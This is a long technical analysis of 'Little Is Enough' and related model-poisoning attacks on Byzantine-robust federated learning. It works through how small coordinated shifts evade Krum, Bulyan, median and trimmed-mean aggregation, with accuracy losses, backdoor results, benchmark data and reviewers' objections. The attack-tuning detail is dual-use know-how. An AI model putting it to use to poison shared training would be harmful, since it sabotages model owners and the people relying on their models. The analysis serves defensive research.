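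The limit depends on the shape of the distribution. With 51 workers, 12 of them attackers, the attacker needs 14 of the 39 honest values, or 36%. The limit is then 0.36σ for a normal distribution and 0.23σ for a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. For an exponential distribution, which is strongly skewed, it is 0.02σ in the direction of the long tail and 0.56σ in the other direction. (The median of an exponential distribution lies 0.31σ below its mean even without an attack.) An attacker who relied on the normal table could therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate the limit.

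Under the i.i.d. assumption, μ_j and σ_j are the same for every worker, so the attacker can estimate them from the corrupted workers' own data. Heterogeneous data change both the spread and the attacker's ability to estimate it.

Baruch and colleagues rely on this assumption when they claim that the attacker need not be omniscient. Suppose that 12 corrupted workers each compute an honest update, then take the mean and standard deviation of the 12 results. Their estimate of μ_j will typically be off by σ/√12 ≈ 0.29σ, and their estimate of σ_j by about a fifth. At z = 0.36 the combined error is about 0.30σ, nearly as large as the shift, and the malicious value falls on the wrong side of the true mean in roughly one coordinate in nine. At z = 1 this almost never happens. The claim is therefore plausible for a dozen attackers, at least if they use more than the smallest shifts. It is weaker for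 three, whose estimate of the mean is typically off by 0.58σ. A lone attacker can't calculate a spread from one update, though with i.i.d. data it could compute several updates from different mini-batches.

Simulations of the attack often skip this estimation. *H+* (2025) and *FedSECA* (2024) take the mean and spread directly from the honest clients, and in *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025) the attackers observe every message to the server. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (2026) explicitly models an omniscient attacker, and Zhang and colleagues class the attack as omniscient. In *Effective and secure federated online learning to rank* (2024), however, the attackers use only the updates they computed themselves before the attack. *FedGraM* (2025) mentions both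 possibilities. Results from the omniscient simulations can't confirm that an attacker limited to its own updates does equally well.

### What the limit does and does not guarantee

Baruch and colleagues used z = 1.5 for MNIST with 12 attackers among 51 workers, which is far above both limits for that setup, 0.60 and 0.36. They had calculated 1.75 for 24 attackers among 50 workers, then lowered it to 1.5 to allow for errors in estimating μ_j and σ_j. They also remarked that with more than 50 workers s may still equal 2, and the limit then rises. But s equals 2 only if the attackers are just short of a majority, and with 12 attackers among 51 workers it is 14.

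If the honest values are normally distributed, only 2.6 of the 39 should lie beyond the malicious one at z = 1.5. The chance of finding 14 there, the number needed to make the malicious value the median, is about one in ten million. If the attackers know the honest mean and spread exactly, their value is never the median in this experiment, whatever the distribution. By the one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality, at most a share 1/(1 + z²) of any set of numbers can lie z or more standard deviations above its mean. For z = 1.5 that is 31%, or 12 of 39.

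The attack still lowered accuracy, so it can work even when z exceeds the limit. The limit is how far the attacker can move the *median* with z. Beyond it, the malicious values are no longer the median, but they still take up m places on one side of the list and push the median towards that side. With 12 copies of a high value at the top, the median of the 51 values is the 26th of the 39 honest ones instead of the 20th, which puts it about 0.4σ above the mean. The median would be the same if the attackers sent a million, so raising z further doesn't change the attack's effect on it.

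A lemma in *Variance Reduced Median-of-Means Estimator for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Inference* (2021) gives a general bound on how far Byzantine workers can move the median. If they make up a share δ of all workers, they can move it by at most the gap between the (½ − δ)/(1 − δ) and ½/(1 − δ) quantiles of the honest values. This bound is tighter than the older result in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) that the median stays between the smallest and largest honest values. When a quarter of the workers are Byzantine, the two quantiles are at one third and two thirds. The gap widens quickly as δ approaches one half, where the quantiles reach the extremes of the honest range.

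A malicious value beyond the limit can also survive a trimmed mean that keeps values near the median, because it only has to be closer to the median than the values the server discards. With z = 1.5 and 12 attackers, 27 honest values in a typical coordinate lie nearer to the median than the malicious ones do. The server keeps exactly 27 values, so it narrowly excludes all 12 malicious copies, but its output still moves by 0.26σ because the median has moved. In other coordinates some copies survive, and the shift averages about a third of σ across coordinates. The plain average moves by about the same amount, 1.5 · 12/51 = 0.35σ, so this calculation does not explain why the trimmed mean did worse than plain averaging in that experiment.

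Later papers often treat z as a tunable setting. *FedSECA* reports that the value calculated from the number of clients was ineffective in a cross-silo setting (a few organisations instead of many devices). It chooses z by its effect on an undefended server instead. *H+* sets z to 0.7. *A Mirror Descent-Based Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Distributed Gradient Descent* (2024) uses 1.5 with 30% of the workers Byzantine, although the two formulas give only 0.84 and 0.57 when there are many workers. A defence that withstands the attack at one z may not withstand it at the most harmful z.

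### One coordinate under different rules

For CIFAR-10, Baruch and colleagues used z = 1 and made 20% of the workers malicious, or about 10 of 51. We can compare the rules at these settings by taking μ_j = 0 and σ_j = 1, placing the 41 honest values at the positions expected of a normal sample, and putting all 10 malicious values at 1.

*Plain average.* The honest values add up to 0 and the malicious ones to 10. The average is 10/51 = 0.20.

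The median is the 26th value from the bottom. About 34 honest values lie below 1, so the 26 lowest values are all honest. The 26th of 41 honest values is at the quantile (26 − 0.5)/41 = 0.622, and Φ(0.31) = 0.622, so the median is 0.31.

*Trimmed mean, keeping the n − 2m values nearest to the median.* The server keeps 31 values. The calculation has three steps:

1. Find the interval around 0.31 that contains 31 values. It extends 0.73 to either side, from −0.42 to 1.04. A normal distribution has 51% of its mass there, which is 21 of the 41 honest values. The 10 malicious values are 0.69 from the median, so they are inside as well.
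2. Find the mean of the 21 honest values. For normal values between a and b it is (φ(a) − φ(b))/(Φ(b) − Φ(a)), where φ is the normal density. This gives (0.365 − 0.232)/0.512 = 0.26.
3. Average everything: (21 · 0.26 + 10 · 1)/31 = 0.50.

The same method gives the other entries in this table. At these settings, Krum gives the malicious update the lowest score, so the server applies that update unchanged.

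| Aggregation rule | Values kept | Malicious values among them | Shift, in units of σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 51 | 10 | 0.20 |
| Trimmed mean, extremes discarded | 31 | 6 or 7 | 0.30 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Trimmed mean, n − m values nearest the median | 41 | 10 | 0.38 |
| Trimmed mean, n − 2m values nearest the median | 31 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Bulyan | 11 | 6 | about 0.8 |
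| Krum | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Every robust rule in the table does worse than the plain average. Baruch and colleagues found the same order on CIFAR-10 for the four rules they compared. Plain averaging kept the most accuracy, followed by the trimmed mean, Bulyan and Krum.

These figures describe a typical coordinate. In an actual round, the median of so few values varies by about 0.2σ either way. Where the median is low, the malicious values are further from it and the server trims some of them. Averaged over many coordinates, the shift of 0.50 drops to roughly 0.4, which is still twice the shift of the plain average.

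### Why trimming enlarges a small shift

In the example, the trimmed mean discards 20 values, all of them honest. About 14 lie below −0.42 and 6 lie above 1.04. The server trims around a median that has already moved up, so it discards more of the low honest values that would have balanced the malicious ones.

The shift comes from two effects. The malicious share rises from 10 of 51 values to 10 of 31, which contributes 0.32. The surviving honest values average 0.26 instead of 0, which contributes the remaining 0.18. When the malicious value is a real outlier, as with the −20 among seven workers, the same trimming removes it and does little harm. Here trimming removes only honest values and biases the average. In the abstract of the published version, Baruch and colleagues describe this as using the defences' own power against them.

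The difference can determine whether a parameter moves in the right direction. Suppose the honest average is 0.3σ and the attackers subtract σ from it. The plain average falls to 0.1σ and stays positive, but the trimmed mean falls to −0.2σ. Xu and colleagues give the general condition for reversing a positive coordinate. Under plain averaging, the attacker needs z > (n/m) · μ_j/σ_j, a threshold of 1.53 in this example. If the aggregation rule outputs the malicious value, the attacker needs only z > μ_j/σ_j, a threshold of 0.3.

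With 10 attackers among 51, the lower limit on κ* means that no aggregation rule can guarantee an error below 0.57σ for arbitrary honest values. The median's error in the example is smaller, at 0.31σ, only because the honest values there are normally distributed. Without that assumption, *Fixing by Mixing* guarantees only that the median's error is at most 2(1 + m/(n − 2m)) standard deviations, or 2.6σ.

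### How Bulyan increases the attackers' share

Bulyan's first stage helps the attackers because, when z is below 1, Krum adds every malicious copy to the selection set before any honest update.

With 10 attackers and z just below 1, all 10 copies enter the selection set of 31, along with 21 honest updates. Krum compares whole vectors, so these 21 are practically a random sample of the honest values in any one coordinate. Because only 21 of the original 41 honest values remain, the median of the set rises to 0.64σ. The second stage keeps the 11 values nearest to this median, about 6 malicious and 5 honest. The malicious share has risen from 20% of all updates to 32% of the selection set and more than half of the final 11, and the output is about 0.8σ.

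The effect is stronger with the most attackers Bulyan permits. With 12 among 51, the malicious copies share the selection set with only 15 honest updates. The attacker now needs only 2 of the 15 honest values to lie farther out than its own, instead of 14 of 39. The later formula gives a limit of Φ(z) < 13/15, or z = 1.11, about three times the limit of 0.36 before selection. At z just below 1, the malicious value is the median of the set in about 71% of coordinates. In those coordinates, the n − 4m = 3 values nearest to the median, which the second stage averages, are all copies of the malicious value, so Bulyan outputs exactly what the attacker sent.

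Baruch and colleagues noted that a limit calculated for a quarter of the workers might look too small to defeat Bulyan, but that attackers can make up almost half of the selection set that reaches the second stage. They put this share at up to 48%, twice the attackers' 24% share of all workers. The exact figure for their experiment is 12/27, or 44%. When Bulyan has the fewest workers it allows, n = 4m + 3, the share is m/(2m + 3), which reaches 48% with 36 attackers among 147 workers and approaches one half as the number of workers grows. Honest updates always keep a majority in the selection set, as Bulyan's design requires, but with the fewest workers allowed they outnumber malicious ones by only three, which gives little protection when the attacker needs only two honest outliers.

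This assumes that the first stage selects every copy. Based on the squared distances, it would select only about 7 of the 12 at z = 1.5, the value in the MNIST experiment. Krum would first choose nine honest updates. Each choice removes an honest neighbour from the malicious updates' scores, until those scores are low enough to compete with the honest ones. Bulyan's output would then move by about 0.45σ in a typical coordinate, compared with 0.26σ for the trimmed mean. Bulyan could therefore do worse than the trimmed mean, as it did in the experiment, even if the malicious share of the selection set stayed well below 44%.

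## How much accuracy is lost on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The calculations above express the attack's effect in units of σ, the ordinary spread of the honest updates. How many more images the model misclassifies as a result depends on the task and the network. Baruch and colleagues measured this in 2019 with two small networks, using designs from El Mhamdi and colleagues.

The MNIST network had one hidden layer of 100 units. After 150 epochs without attackers or a defence, it classified 96.1% of the test images correctly. The CIFAR-10 network had seven layers, two of them convolutional (layers that slide small filters across the image), and reached 59.6% after 400 epochs. Both datasets have ten classes, so a model that guesses scores about 10%. Both networks used a learning rate of 0.1. The standard set-up had 51 workers, of which 12 were malicious, the most Bulyan allows for that total.

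The server in these experiments tests the model after every round and keeps the version with the highest accuracy on the test images. The paper's tables list these highest accuracies. This favours the defender, because a server that kept the last version could end up with a worse model.

### What a shift costs when every worker makes it

To find out how large a shift must be to reduce accuracy, Baruch and colleagues first let the attacker control all 51 workers. Every worker shifted each parameter j by z standard deviations (zσ_j), and the server took the plain average. Each round therefore left every parameter that far from where honest training would have put it.

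| Shift by all workers | MNIST accuracy | Points lost | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.1% | – | 59.6% | – |
| 0.5σ | 89.0% | 7.1 | 28.4% | 31.2 |
| 1σ | 82.4% | 13.7 | 20.9% | 38.7 |
| 1.5σ | 77.8% | 18.3 | 17.5% | 42.1 |

On CIFAR-10, a shift of only half a standard deviation (0.5σ) cuts the model's accuracy from 59.6% to 28.4%. Tripling the shift to 1.5σ lowers it to 17.5%, a smaller drop because the model is already much closer to the 10% expected from guessing. On MNIST, accuracy falls more evenly as the shift grows, and the model still classifies more than three quarters of the digits correctly at the largest shift.

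Baruch and colleagues attribute the difference to task difficulty. MNIST is easy, so the workers' updates soon point in similar directions, and a shift that stays within their spread must be small. The updates vary more on CIFAR-10, so the same z allows a larger and more harmful shift.

### Losses on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the workers malicious

For CIFAR-10, Baruch and colleagues made 20% of the workers malicious and set z = 1. They report that accuracy dropped by 28% under plain averaging, 45% under the trimmed mean, 52% under Bulyan and 66% under Krum.

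These figures must be percentages of the original accuracy, not percentage points. A fall of 66 points from 59.6% would give a negative accuracy, and a fall of 52 points would leave 7.6%, which is worse than guessing. The same paper also describes a fall from 59.6% to 54.2% as a 9% degradation, which is true only in relative terms because the difference is 5.4 points.

The fourth column of the table below converts each drop in accuracy into the shift that would leave the same accuracy if all workers applied it. These values are linearly interpolated from the measurements in the previous table. The true curve of accuracy against shift seems to flatten as the shift grows, so the values for plain averaging and the trimmed mean are upper limits. The last column repeats the shifts calculated earlier for one coordinate, averaged over many coordinates.

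| Aggregation rule | Reported drop | Accuracy left | Equivalent shift by all workers | Calculated shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 42.9% | at most 0.27σ | 0.20σ |
| Trimmed mean, n − 2m values nearest the median | 45% | 32.8% | at most 0.43σ | about 0.4σ |
| Bulyan | 52% | 28.6% | 0.5σ | about 0.65σ |
| Krum | 66% | 20.3% | about 1σ | 1σ |

Krum's accuracy is almost the same as the 20.9% that remained when all 51 workers shifted by 1σ. This is expected if Krum chose the malicious update in nearly every round, since the model then moves exactly as it did in that experiment. About ten workers had as much control over the model as all 51 did there. However, the curve is fairly flat in this region, so Krum may have occasionally chosen an honest update.

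The plain average and the trimmed mean also agree well with the calculation. Bulyan does not fit as closely. Its shift is 0.8σ in a typical coordinate and roughly 0.65σ on average, but the measured accuracy corresponds to a shift of only 0.5σ. Bulyan's first stage may have left out some of the malicious copies, but the accuracies alone are not enough to tell.

All four drops are measured against plain averaging without an attack, so they include any accuracy a rule loses when nobody attacks. Krum probably loses some, because it relies on one worker's noisy update. This matters most when there are few attackers. The 33% drop under Krum with about three attackers leaves an accuracy of 39.9%. If Krum had chosen the malicious update in every round, accuracy would have been near 20% again, because the number of workers who sent an update makes no difference once Krum has chosen it. Krum therefore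 probably chose honest updates in many of the rounds. This is plausible if distances in a real network vary more than the calculation assumes, because the scores calculated for three attackers are close, at 88 and 92.

### Losses on MNIST

For MNIST, Baruch and colleagues used all 12 attackers and z = 1.5. They plotted the accuracies without giving figures, but reported that plain averaging did best, followed by the trimmed mean, Bulyan and then Krum. The experiment with all workers shifted suggests the approximate accuracies. Plain averaging moved the model by about 0.36σ per round, which should leave an accuracy of about 91%. Krum should leave about 78% if it always picked the malicious update.

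These figures don't support Baruch and colleagues' claim, in the abstract of the published version, that fewer than 25% of the workers can degrade accuracy by 50% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a harder dataset with 100 classes). In the first version, they made this claim only for CIFAR-10, where Bulyan and Krum lost more than half their accuracy. On MNIST, even a 1.5σ shift by every worker reduced accuracy by only 19%. The published claim must rest on other settings, perhaps a larger z.

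### Why plain averaging did best and is still unsafe

Baruch and colleagues call it ironic that using no defence worked best against the attack. The robust rules did worse because they discard honest values that would have diluted the malicious shift, as calculated earlier.

Plain averaging did best against the small shifts, but it lost 16.7 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10. A server still needs filtering, because one huge vector is enough to ruin a plain average.

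An attacker also doesn't need to know which rule the server uses. Baruch and colleagues suggest having one malicious worker send a huge vector in case the server averages, while the others send the small shift in case it filters. This weakens the attack only slightly. If 11 of the 12 attackers send the shifted update and the server runs Krum, 10 of the malicious update's 37 nearest neighbours are copies and 27 are honest. Its score is 27(1 + z²)σ²d, against 74σ²d for an honest update, so Krum still selects it up to z = 1.32, compared with 1.36 when all 12 send the shifted update.

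### Backdoors

Baruch and colleagues also tested backdoors, which make a model give a chosen wrong answer on particular inputs and behave normally otherwise. The main tests used 12 of 51 workers and a z of only 0.2. When the target was a single training image, the model gave the chosen answer more than 95% of the time. Overall accuracy stayed above 95% on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 it ranged from 54.2% under Bulyan to 58.4% under plain averaging. When the target was every image marked with a certain pixel pattern in one corner, the backdoor worked under the three robust rules on at least 99.9% of marked images on MNIST and between 80.7% and 95.1% on CIFAR-10, where accuracy on ordinary images fell to between 51.9% and 55.6%. Under plain averaging, it worked on only 36.9% of marked images on MNIST and 7.3% on CIFAR-10. In a further MNIST test with z = 1, however, the backdoor worked on every marked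 image under plain averaging, and accuracy on ordinary images was still 95.6%.

### The reviewers' objections

In its published summary review of the paper, NeurIPS (2019) calls the attack strong and useful but asks for a clearer threat model, because some of the defences may still be robust in the setting they were designed for.

One of the three reviewers of Baruch and colleagues' paper found the experiments oversimplified and considered three models on small datasets, with one fixed arrangement of workers, far from enough to validate an attack. The reviewer also asked for a rule that predicts when the attack breaks a given defence. The limits on z calculated earlier for Krum and the median partly provide such a rule, but only for idealised updates.

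The same reviewer pointed out that the paper overlooks DRACO, a 2018 scheme in which workers compute gradients redundantly. DRACO makes no assumption about what a Byzantine worker sends, so making a shift small does not get it past DRACO. Baruch and colleagues' claim to defeat all existing defences was therefore too broad. However, DRACO needs several workers to process the same data, which makes it a poor fit for federated learning, where each client's data stay private.

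Another reviewer wondered whether the main message was a tautology, that defences fail when their assumptions don't hold, and asked more precisely when honest workers vary too much for robust statistics to help. The objection has some force, because Blanchard and colleagues had already stated that Krum's theorem requires the noise to be small compared with the gradient. The experiments added evidence that even a network for MNIST can violate such conditions badly enough to lose accuracy.

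The third reviewer's question, mentioned earlier, was what the malicious workers knew, and the answer changes some of the results. The Krum scores of 88 for three attackers and 92 for an honest worker (at z = 1, in units of σ²d) assume that the attackers know the honest mean and spread exactly. Now let them estimate both quantities from their own three updates, with the usual formula for the standard deviation (division by m − 1):

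1. The error in the estimated mean adds a third of σ²d to their squared distance from every honest update.
2. Each of these distances rises from 2σ²d to 2.33σ²d.
3. Among their 46 nearest neighbours, 44 are honest, so the score becomes 44 · 2.33 = 103. Krum rejects the update.

If the attackers divide by m instead, they underestimate the spread, so their actual shift is smaller and the score drops back to 88. With ten attackers the choice of formula doesn't matter, because even the usual one gives a score of 63 against 78. The 66% drop under Krum is therefore credible for attackers who see only their own data, but the 33% drop with 5% of the workers may depend on better information or a lucky choice of formula.

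The reviewer also argued that untargeted attacks can be useful, since a company could gain from sabotaging a competitor's training. Baruch and colleagues had called these attacks not very interesting, because the attacker gains nothing afterwards and the server detects the poor accuracy and responds. The reviewer replied that the server may not detect poor accuracy on a new task, where the expected accuracy may be unknown.

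### The FLPoison benchmark

FLPoison, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, addresses the objection about models and set-ups more fully. It tests 15 attacks against 17 defences. Eight of the attacks are untargeted model-poisoning attacks, including Little Is Enough. It uses LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on MNIST and the much larger ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

Zhang and colleagues ran every combination on i.i.d. data and on heterogeneous data, where each client has a different mix of classes. They also compared two training protocols, FedSGD, in which clients report after one local step, and FedOpt, in which they report after several. This makes 2,040 combinations. The table shows accuracy averaged over the defences, without an attack and under Little Is Enough.

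| Dataset and protocol | Data | No attack | Little Is Enough | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FedSGD | i.i.d. | 96.9% | 88.7% | 8.2 |
| MNIST, FedSGD | heterogeneous | 93.7% | 31.6% | 62.1 |
| MNIST, FedOpt | i.i.d. | 98.5% | 53.1% | 45.4 |
| MNIST, FedOpt | heterogeneous | 91.4% | 56.8% | 34.6 |
| CIFAR-10, FedSGD | i.i.d. | 74.7% | 74.4% | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10, FedSGD | heterogeneous | 63.0% | 57.7% | 5.3 |
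| CIFAR-10, FedOpt | average of both | about 73.5% | 74.1% | none |

Averaged over the four MNIST settings, the attack lowers accuracy from 95.1% to 57.6%, making it the third strongest of the eight attacks. The strongest is inner product manipulation, in which attackers send a multiple of the honest average with its sign reversed, and it lowers accuracy to 56.4%. On CIFAR-10 the attack lowers accuracy only from 71.2% to 70.1% and is the weakest of the eight. In the 2019 experiments, by contrast, it did much more damage on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

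The formula for z contains only the numbers of workers and attackers, so it can't give a smaller z for one dataset than for another unless those numbers differ. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless say that it gives values too small for CIFAR-10, and conclude that an attacker has to tune z by hand.

The benchmark used two configurations, 24 attackers among 50 clients and 4 among 20, and probably tested MNIST with the first and CIFAR-10 with the second. Zhang and colleagues used 50 clients when they varied the share of attackers on MNIST, and they illustrate their division of the CIFAR-10 data with 20 clients. The corrected formula gives z = 1.43 for the first configuration. For the second, it gives Φ(z) < 9/16, or z = 0.16. If so, under plain averaging the attack would move the MNIST model by 0.69σ per round and the CIFAR-10 model by 0.03σ, about 22 times less.

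If this reading is right, the CIFAR-10 figures show only that the attack is weak when a fifth of the clients use the formula's z, not that a ResNet-18 withstands small shifts in general. In 2019 the same share of attackers did great damage on CIFAR-10 with z = 1, six times the formula's value. Cruder attacks, such as sending random noise, were effective on CIFAR-10 in the benchmark partly because no formula limited their size, and several defences were poor at removing even large outliers.

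The MNIST losses also varied widely around their average. With FedSGD and i.i.d. data, the conditions closest to those of 2019, the attack reduced accuracy by only 8.2 points, and only one of the other seven attacks did less damage. With heterogeneous data the loss rose to 62.1 points, as expected if clients' updates differ more and σ_j grows. Under FedOpt, however, the loss was greater with i.i.d. data. Zhang and colleagues state that all the untargeted attacks do more harm under FedSGD than under FedOpt, but for Little Is Enough on MNIST the average loss was 35 points under FedSGD and 40 under FedOpt.

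The benchmark's tables average each defence's results over all eight untargeted attacks, so they don't show how well a defence works against Little Is Enough alone.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4% | 57.2% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% |
| Trimmed mean, extremes discarded | 59.1% | 61.8% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 72.5% | 68.8% |
| Geometric median | 59.5% | 66.8% |
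| Bulyan | 56.4% | 63.0% |
| Centered clipping | 66.8% | 61.9% |
| DnC | 83.3% | 69.8% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% |

On MNIST, plain averaging again beats Krum, Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and Bulyan. On CIFAR-10 it does worse than every other rule in the table, which supports the warning against relying on it. The two best defences, FLTrust and DnC, use more than distances. FLTrust compares each client's update with one the server computes from its own small, clean dataset. DnC finds the direction in which the updates vary most and removes the updates that lie furthest along it.

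With 24 attackers, Krum's guarantee requires at least 51 clients and Bulyan's at least 99. If the MNIST experiments had 50 clients, neither guarantee applied, so the two rules' low scores are weak evidence of how they perform when their guarantees hold. A setting with 4 attackers among 20 clients meets both requirements.

FLPoison therefore covers much more than two small networks and one arrangement of workers. But its Little Is Enough attackers read the honest updates, so it doesn't show how well the attack works without that access. Zhang and colleagues also left this attack out when they raised the share of attackers from 10% to 48%, so the benchmark doesn't show how quickly the attack's damage grows with that share.

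### Measurements from 2026

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) tested ResNet-20, a smaller network than ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with 17 workers, heterogeneous data and mini-batches of four images. The defences were Krum, the trimmed mean, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median. Using momentum on the workers helped, but accuracy still stayed below the baseline with all four defences under Little Is Enough and the two other attacks tested.

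Batch size affects comparisons with other work. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) also trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 against Little Is Enough, but with 25 clients and batches of 32. Sampling noise shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so it is √8 ≈ 2.8 times as large with four images as with 32, and the same z gives a shift up to 2.8 times as large. Readers can't tell which defence is better from the accuracies in two papers without also knowing the batch size, z and the share of attackers.

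*Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via QUBO-Based Client Selection on Quantum Annealers* (2026) tests several variants of Little Is Enough on MNIST and other datasets, with a network of about 159,000 parameters. As in many earlier simulations, the attackers take the mean and standard deviation directly from the honest clients' gradients.

Summary figures for new defences need the same care. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) reports an average accuracy loss below 4% for a defence that excludes updates pointing in an unusual direction, but an average over several attacks can hide a large loss under one of them. *TinyGuard* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and Aghapour, 2026) reports accuracies of up to 95% under reversed signs, enlarged updates, added noise and false labels. Its defence looks for clients whose summary statistics,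 such as the length of the update, are far from the median. Good results against a client that multiplies its update by a large factor are no evidence that the defence would work when a client moves each parameter by a fraction of σ.

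## Why an update close to the true gradient can still do harm

The harm an attacker does depends on the direction of the shift as well as its size. With a small learning rate γ, the server's step changes the cost by about −γ⟨F, g⟩, where F is the aggregated update and g is the true gradient, so the cost falls only if the inner product ⟨F, g⟩ is positive. Distance-based defences limit ‖F − g‖, but a short distance doesn't guarantee a positive inner product.

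### A close vector with a negative inner product

In a model with two parameters, where honest noise has a standard deviation of 1 in each, an honest update typically lies √2 ≈ 1.4 away from the true gradient g. The attacker sends g + (−1, 0), which is only 1 away.

| Stage of training | True gradient g | Malicious update | Inner product with g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (5, 0) | (4, 0) | +20 |
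| Middle | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | +2 |
| Late | (0.5, 0) | (−0.5, 0) | −0.25 |

The shift is the same in all three rows. Early in training it only shortens the step, but late in training it reverses the step and the loss rises. In general, every vector within a distance r of g has a positive inner product with g only if r is smaller than ‖g‖. The definition of (α, f)-resilience includes the same condition.

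Late in training, many honest updates point the wrong way too. In the last row, the first coordinate of an honest update has a 31% chance of being negative. But honest errors are independent, so the average of 40 honest updates has a negative first coordinate in fewer than one in a thousand rounds. Colluding attackers all err in the same direction, so averaging doesn't remove their error.

The attack becomes easier as training approaches an optimum, because the gradient shrinks and the sampling noise does not. Eventually the gradient is shorter than the distance that a defence must tolerate because of that noise.

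### Inner-product manipulation

*Fall of Empires* turns this observation into an attack called inner-product manipulation. All m Byzantine workers send −ε·v̄, where v̄ is the average of the honest updates and ε is a positive number. Under plain averaging the server obtains

((n − m) − εm)/n · v̄,

which points the wrong way only if ε is greater than (n − m)/m. With a fifth of the workers malicious, ε must exceed 4. The median and Krum can fail at much smaller values.

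Suppose the three honest values are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and the two Byzantine values are −4 and −2. The honest mean is 0.1, but the median of all five values is −0.1, which has the opposite sign. Any two negative Byzantine values would make the median negative here.

*Fall of Empires* proves a condition for the largest possible minority, n = 2m + 1. If the honest values have a standard deviation of at least σ in every coordinate, and every coordinate of the gradient satisfies

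|g_j| < σ/√(n − m − 1),

then some choice of Byzantine updates gives the median a negative inner product with g on average. For 25 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, the threshold is 0.29σ. With normal noise the true threshold is far higher. The median is then the most extreme of 13 honest values, which on average lies 1.67σ from the mean, so the attackers can reverse any coordinate with |g_j| below 1.67σ. With very skewed noise, however, the stated condition can be too weak. The proof relies on the spread within the 13 values, which can usually be much smaller than σ if σ comes mostly from rare extreme values.

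A smaller minority of Byzantine workers moves the median less. With 12 among 51, the median moves by at most about 0.4σ in a typical coordinate, so only coordinates whose mean is within 0.4σ of zero can change sign.

The theorem for Krum covers n = 2m + 3 workers. It assumes that every honest update lies within ‖v̄‖ of v̄, and that ε‖v̄‖ is at most the smallest distance between two honest updates. Krum then selects −ε·v̄ if the number of honest workers exceeds 2(ε + 2)²/ε² + 2. This threshold is 20 for ε = 1 and 884 for ε = 0.1.

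These numbers are much larger than the attack needs in many dimensions. The vector −ε·v̄ lies (1 + ε)‖v̄‖ from the honest average, and the earlier calculation of Krum's scores depends only on the length of the shift. Krum therefore selects the malicious update as long as

(1 + ε)‖v̄‖ < √((n − 3)/(n − 2m − 1)) · σ√d.

For 25 workers, 11 of them Byzantine, the square root of the fraction is 3.3. At ε = 1, Krum reverses the step if v̄ is shorter than 1.7σ√d, where σ√d is the typical length of the noise in one honest update. At ε = 10, Krum reverses the step only if v̄ is shorter than 0.30σ√d. The noise that remains in an average of 14 honest updates already has a length of 0.27σ√d, so the length of v̄ would have to fall in a very narrow range for the attack to work.

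### The experiments on CIFAR-10

*Fall of Empires* tested both rules on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, mini-batches of 50 images and a network with four convolutional layers. The attack started only after some epochs of honest training, and each experiment ran ten times. The paper plots the results without stating accuracies.

| Rule | Byzantine workers | Values of ε tested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
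| Coordinate-wise median | 12 | 10, 0.1, 0, −10 | failed at 10 and 0.1, stopped improving at 0, withstood −10 |
| Krum | 11 | 0.1, 0.5, 1, 10 | failed at small values, including 1, but withstood a large one |

The result for Krum agrees with the calculation. The median fails at ε = 0, where the 12 Byzantine workers send only zeros, because the middle of the 25 values in a coordinate is then zero unless all 13 honest values have the same sign. When the gradient is small compared with the noise, that almost never happens, so the median is exactly zero in nearly every coordinate and the model stays where it is.

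Earlier tests missed these failures because of the attacks they used. Blanchard and colleagues sent a greatly enlarged reversed gradient, which corresponds to a large ε and which Krum rejects. Yin and colleagues changed the labels of the training data, which probably puts Byzantine values on both sides of the honest ones.

A small ε also limits the damage per round. If the server adopts −0.1·v̄, the model takes a step that is only a tenth of the normal size, but in the direction that increases the loss, which is enough to prevent further learning.

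### How the Little Is Enough shift differs

The Little Is Enough attack bases the size of its shift on the spread σ_j and uses the same sign in every coordinate, whatever the gradient's direction. If the spread is equal in all coordinates and the gradient's coordinates are positive or negative at random, only about 1/√d of the shift's length lies along the gradient. For the MNIST network, with √d ≈ 283, the angle between the shift and the gradient is typically within about 0.2 degrees of a right angle.

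A shift of length zσ√d directly against the gradient makes the inner product negative if zσ√d exceeds ‖g‖. The Little Is Enough shift would have to be roughly 283 times as long to do the same, and even then only if it happened to point against the gradient. It can still raise the loss, because a long sideways step moves the model out of the region where the gradient reliably predicts how the loss changes, and because a shift that keeps its sign adds up over many rounds.

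The resulting update can even be better aligned with the gradient than an honest one. Suppose the gradient is half as long as the noise, ‖g‖ = 0.5σ√d. The cosine of the angle between an honest update and the gradient is then about 0.5/√(0.25 + 1) = 0.45. For a malicious update with z = 0.3, it is 0.5/√(0.25 + 0.09) = 0.86. Xu and colleagues prove more generally that if the data are i.i.d. and z is small enough, the malicious update can be better aligned with the average gradient than some honest updates. Comparing angles would expose −ε·v̄, which points directly opposite to v̄, but not a small Little Is Enough shift.

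### Min-Max and Min-Sum

*Fall of Empires* fixes the direction and leaves the length to the attacker. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, ask how far an attacker can move in a harmful direction while staying within the distances found among honest updates. Every malicious worker sends the same vector

u = v̄ + c·p,

where p is a fixed direction and c is the largest number that satisfies a constraint. They propose two constraints:

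- Min-Max: the distance from u to any honest update must not exceed the largest distance between two honest updates, max_i ‖u − v_i‖ ≤ max_{i,j} ‖v_i − v_j‖.
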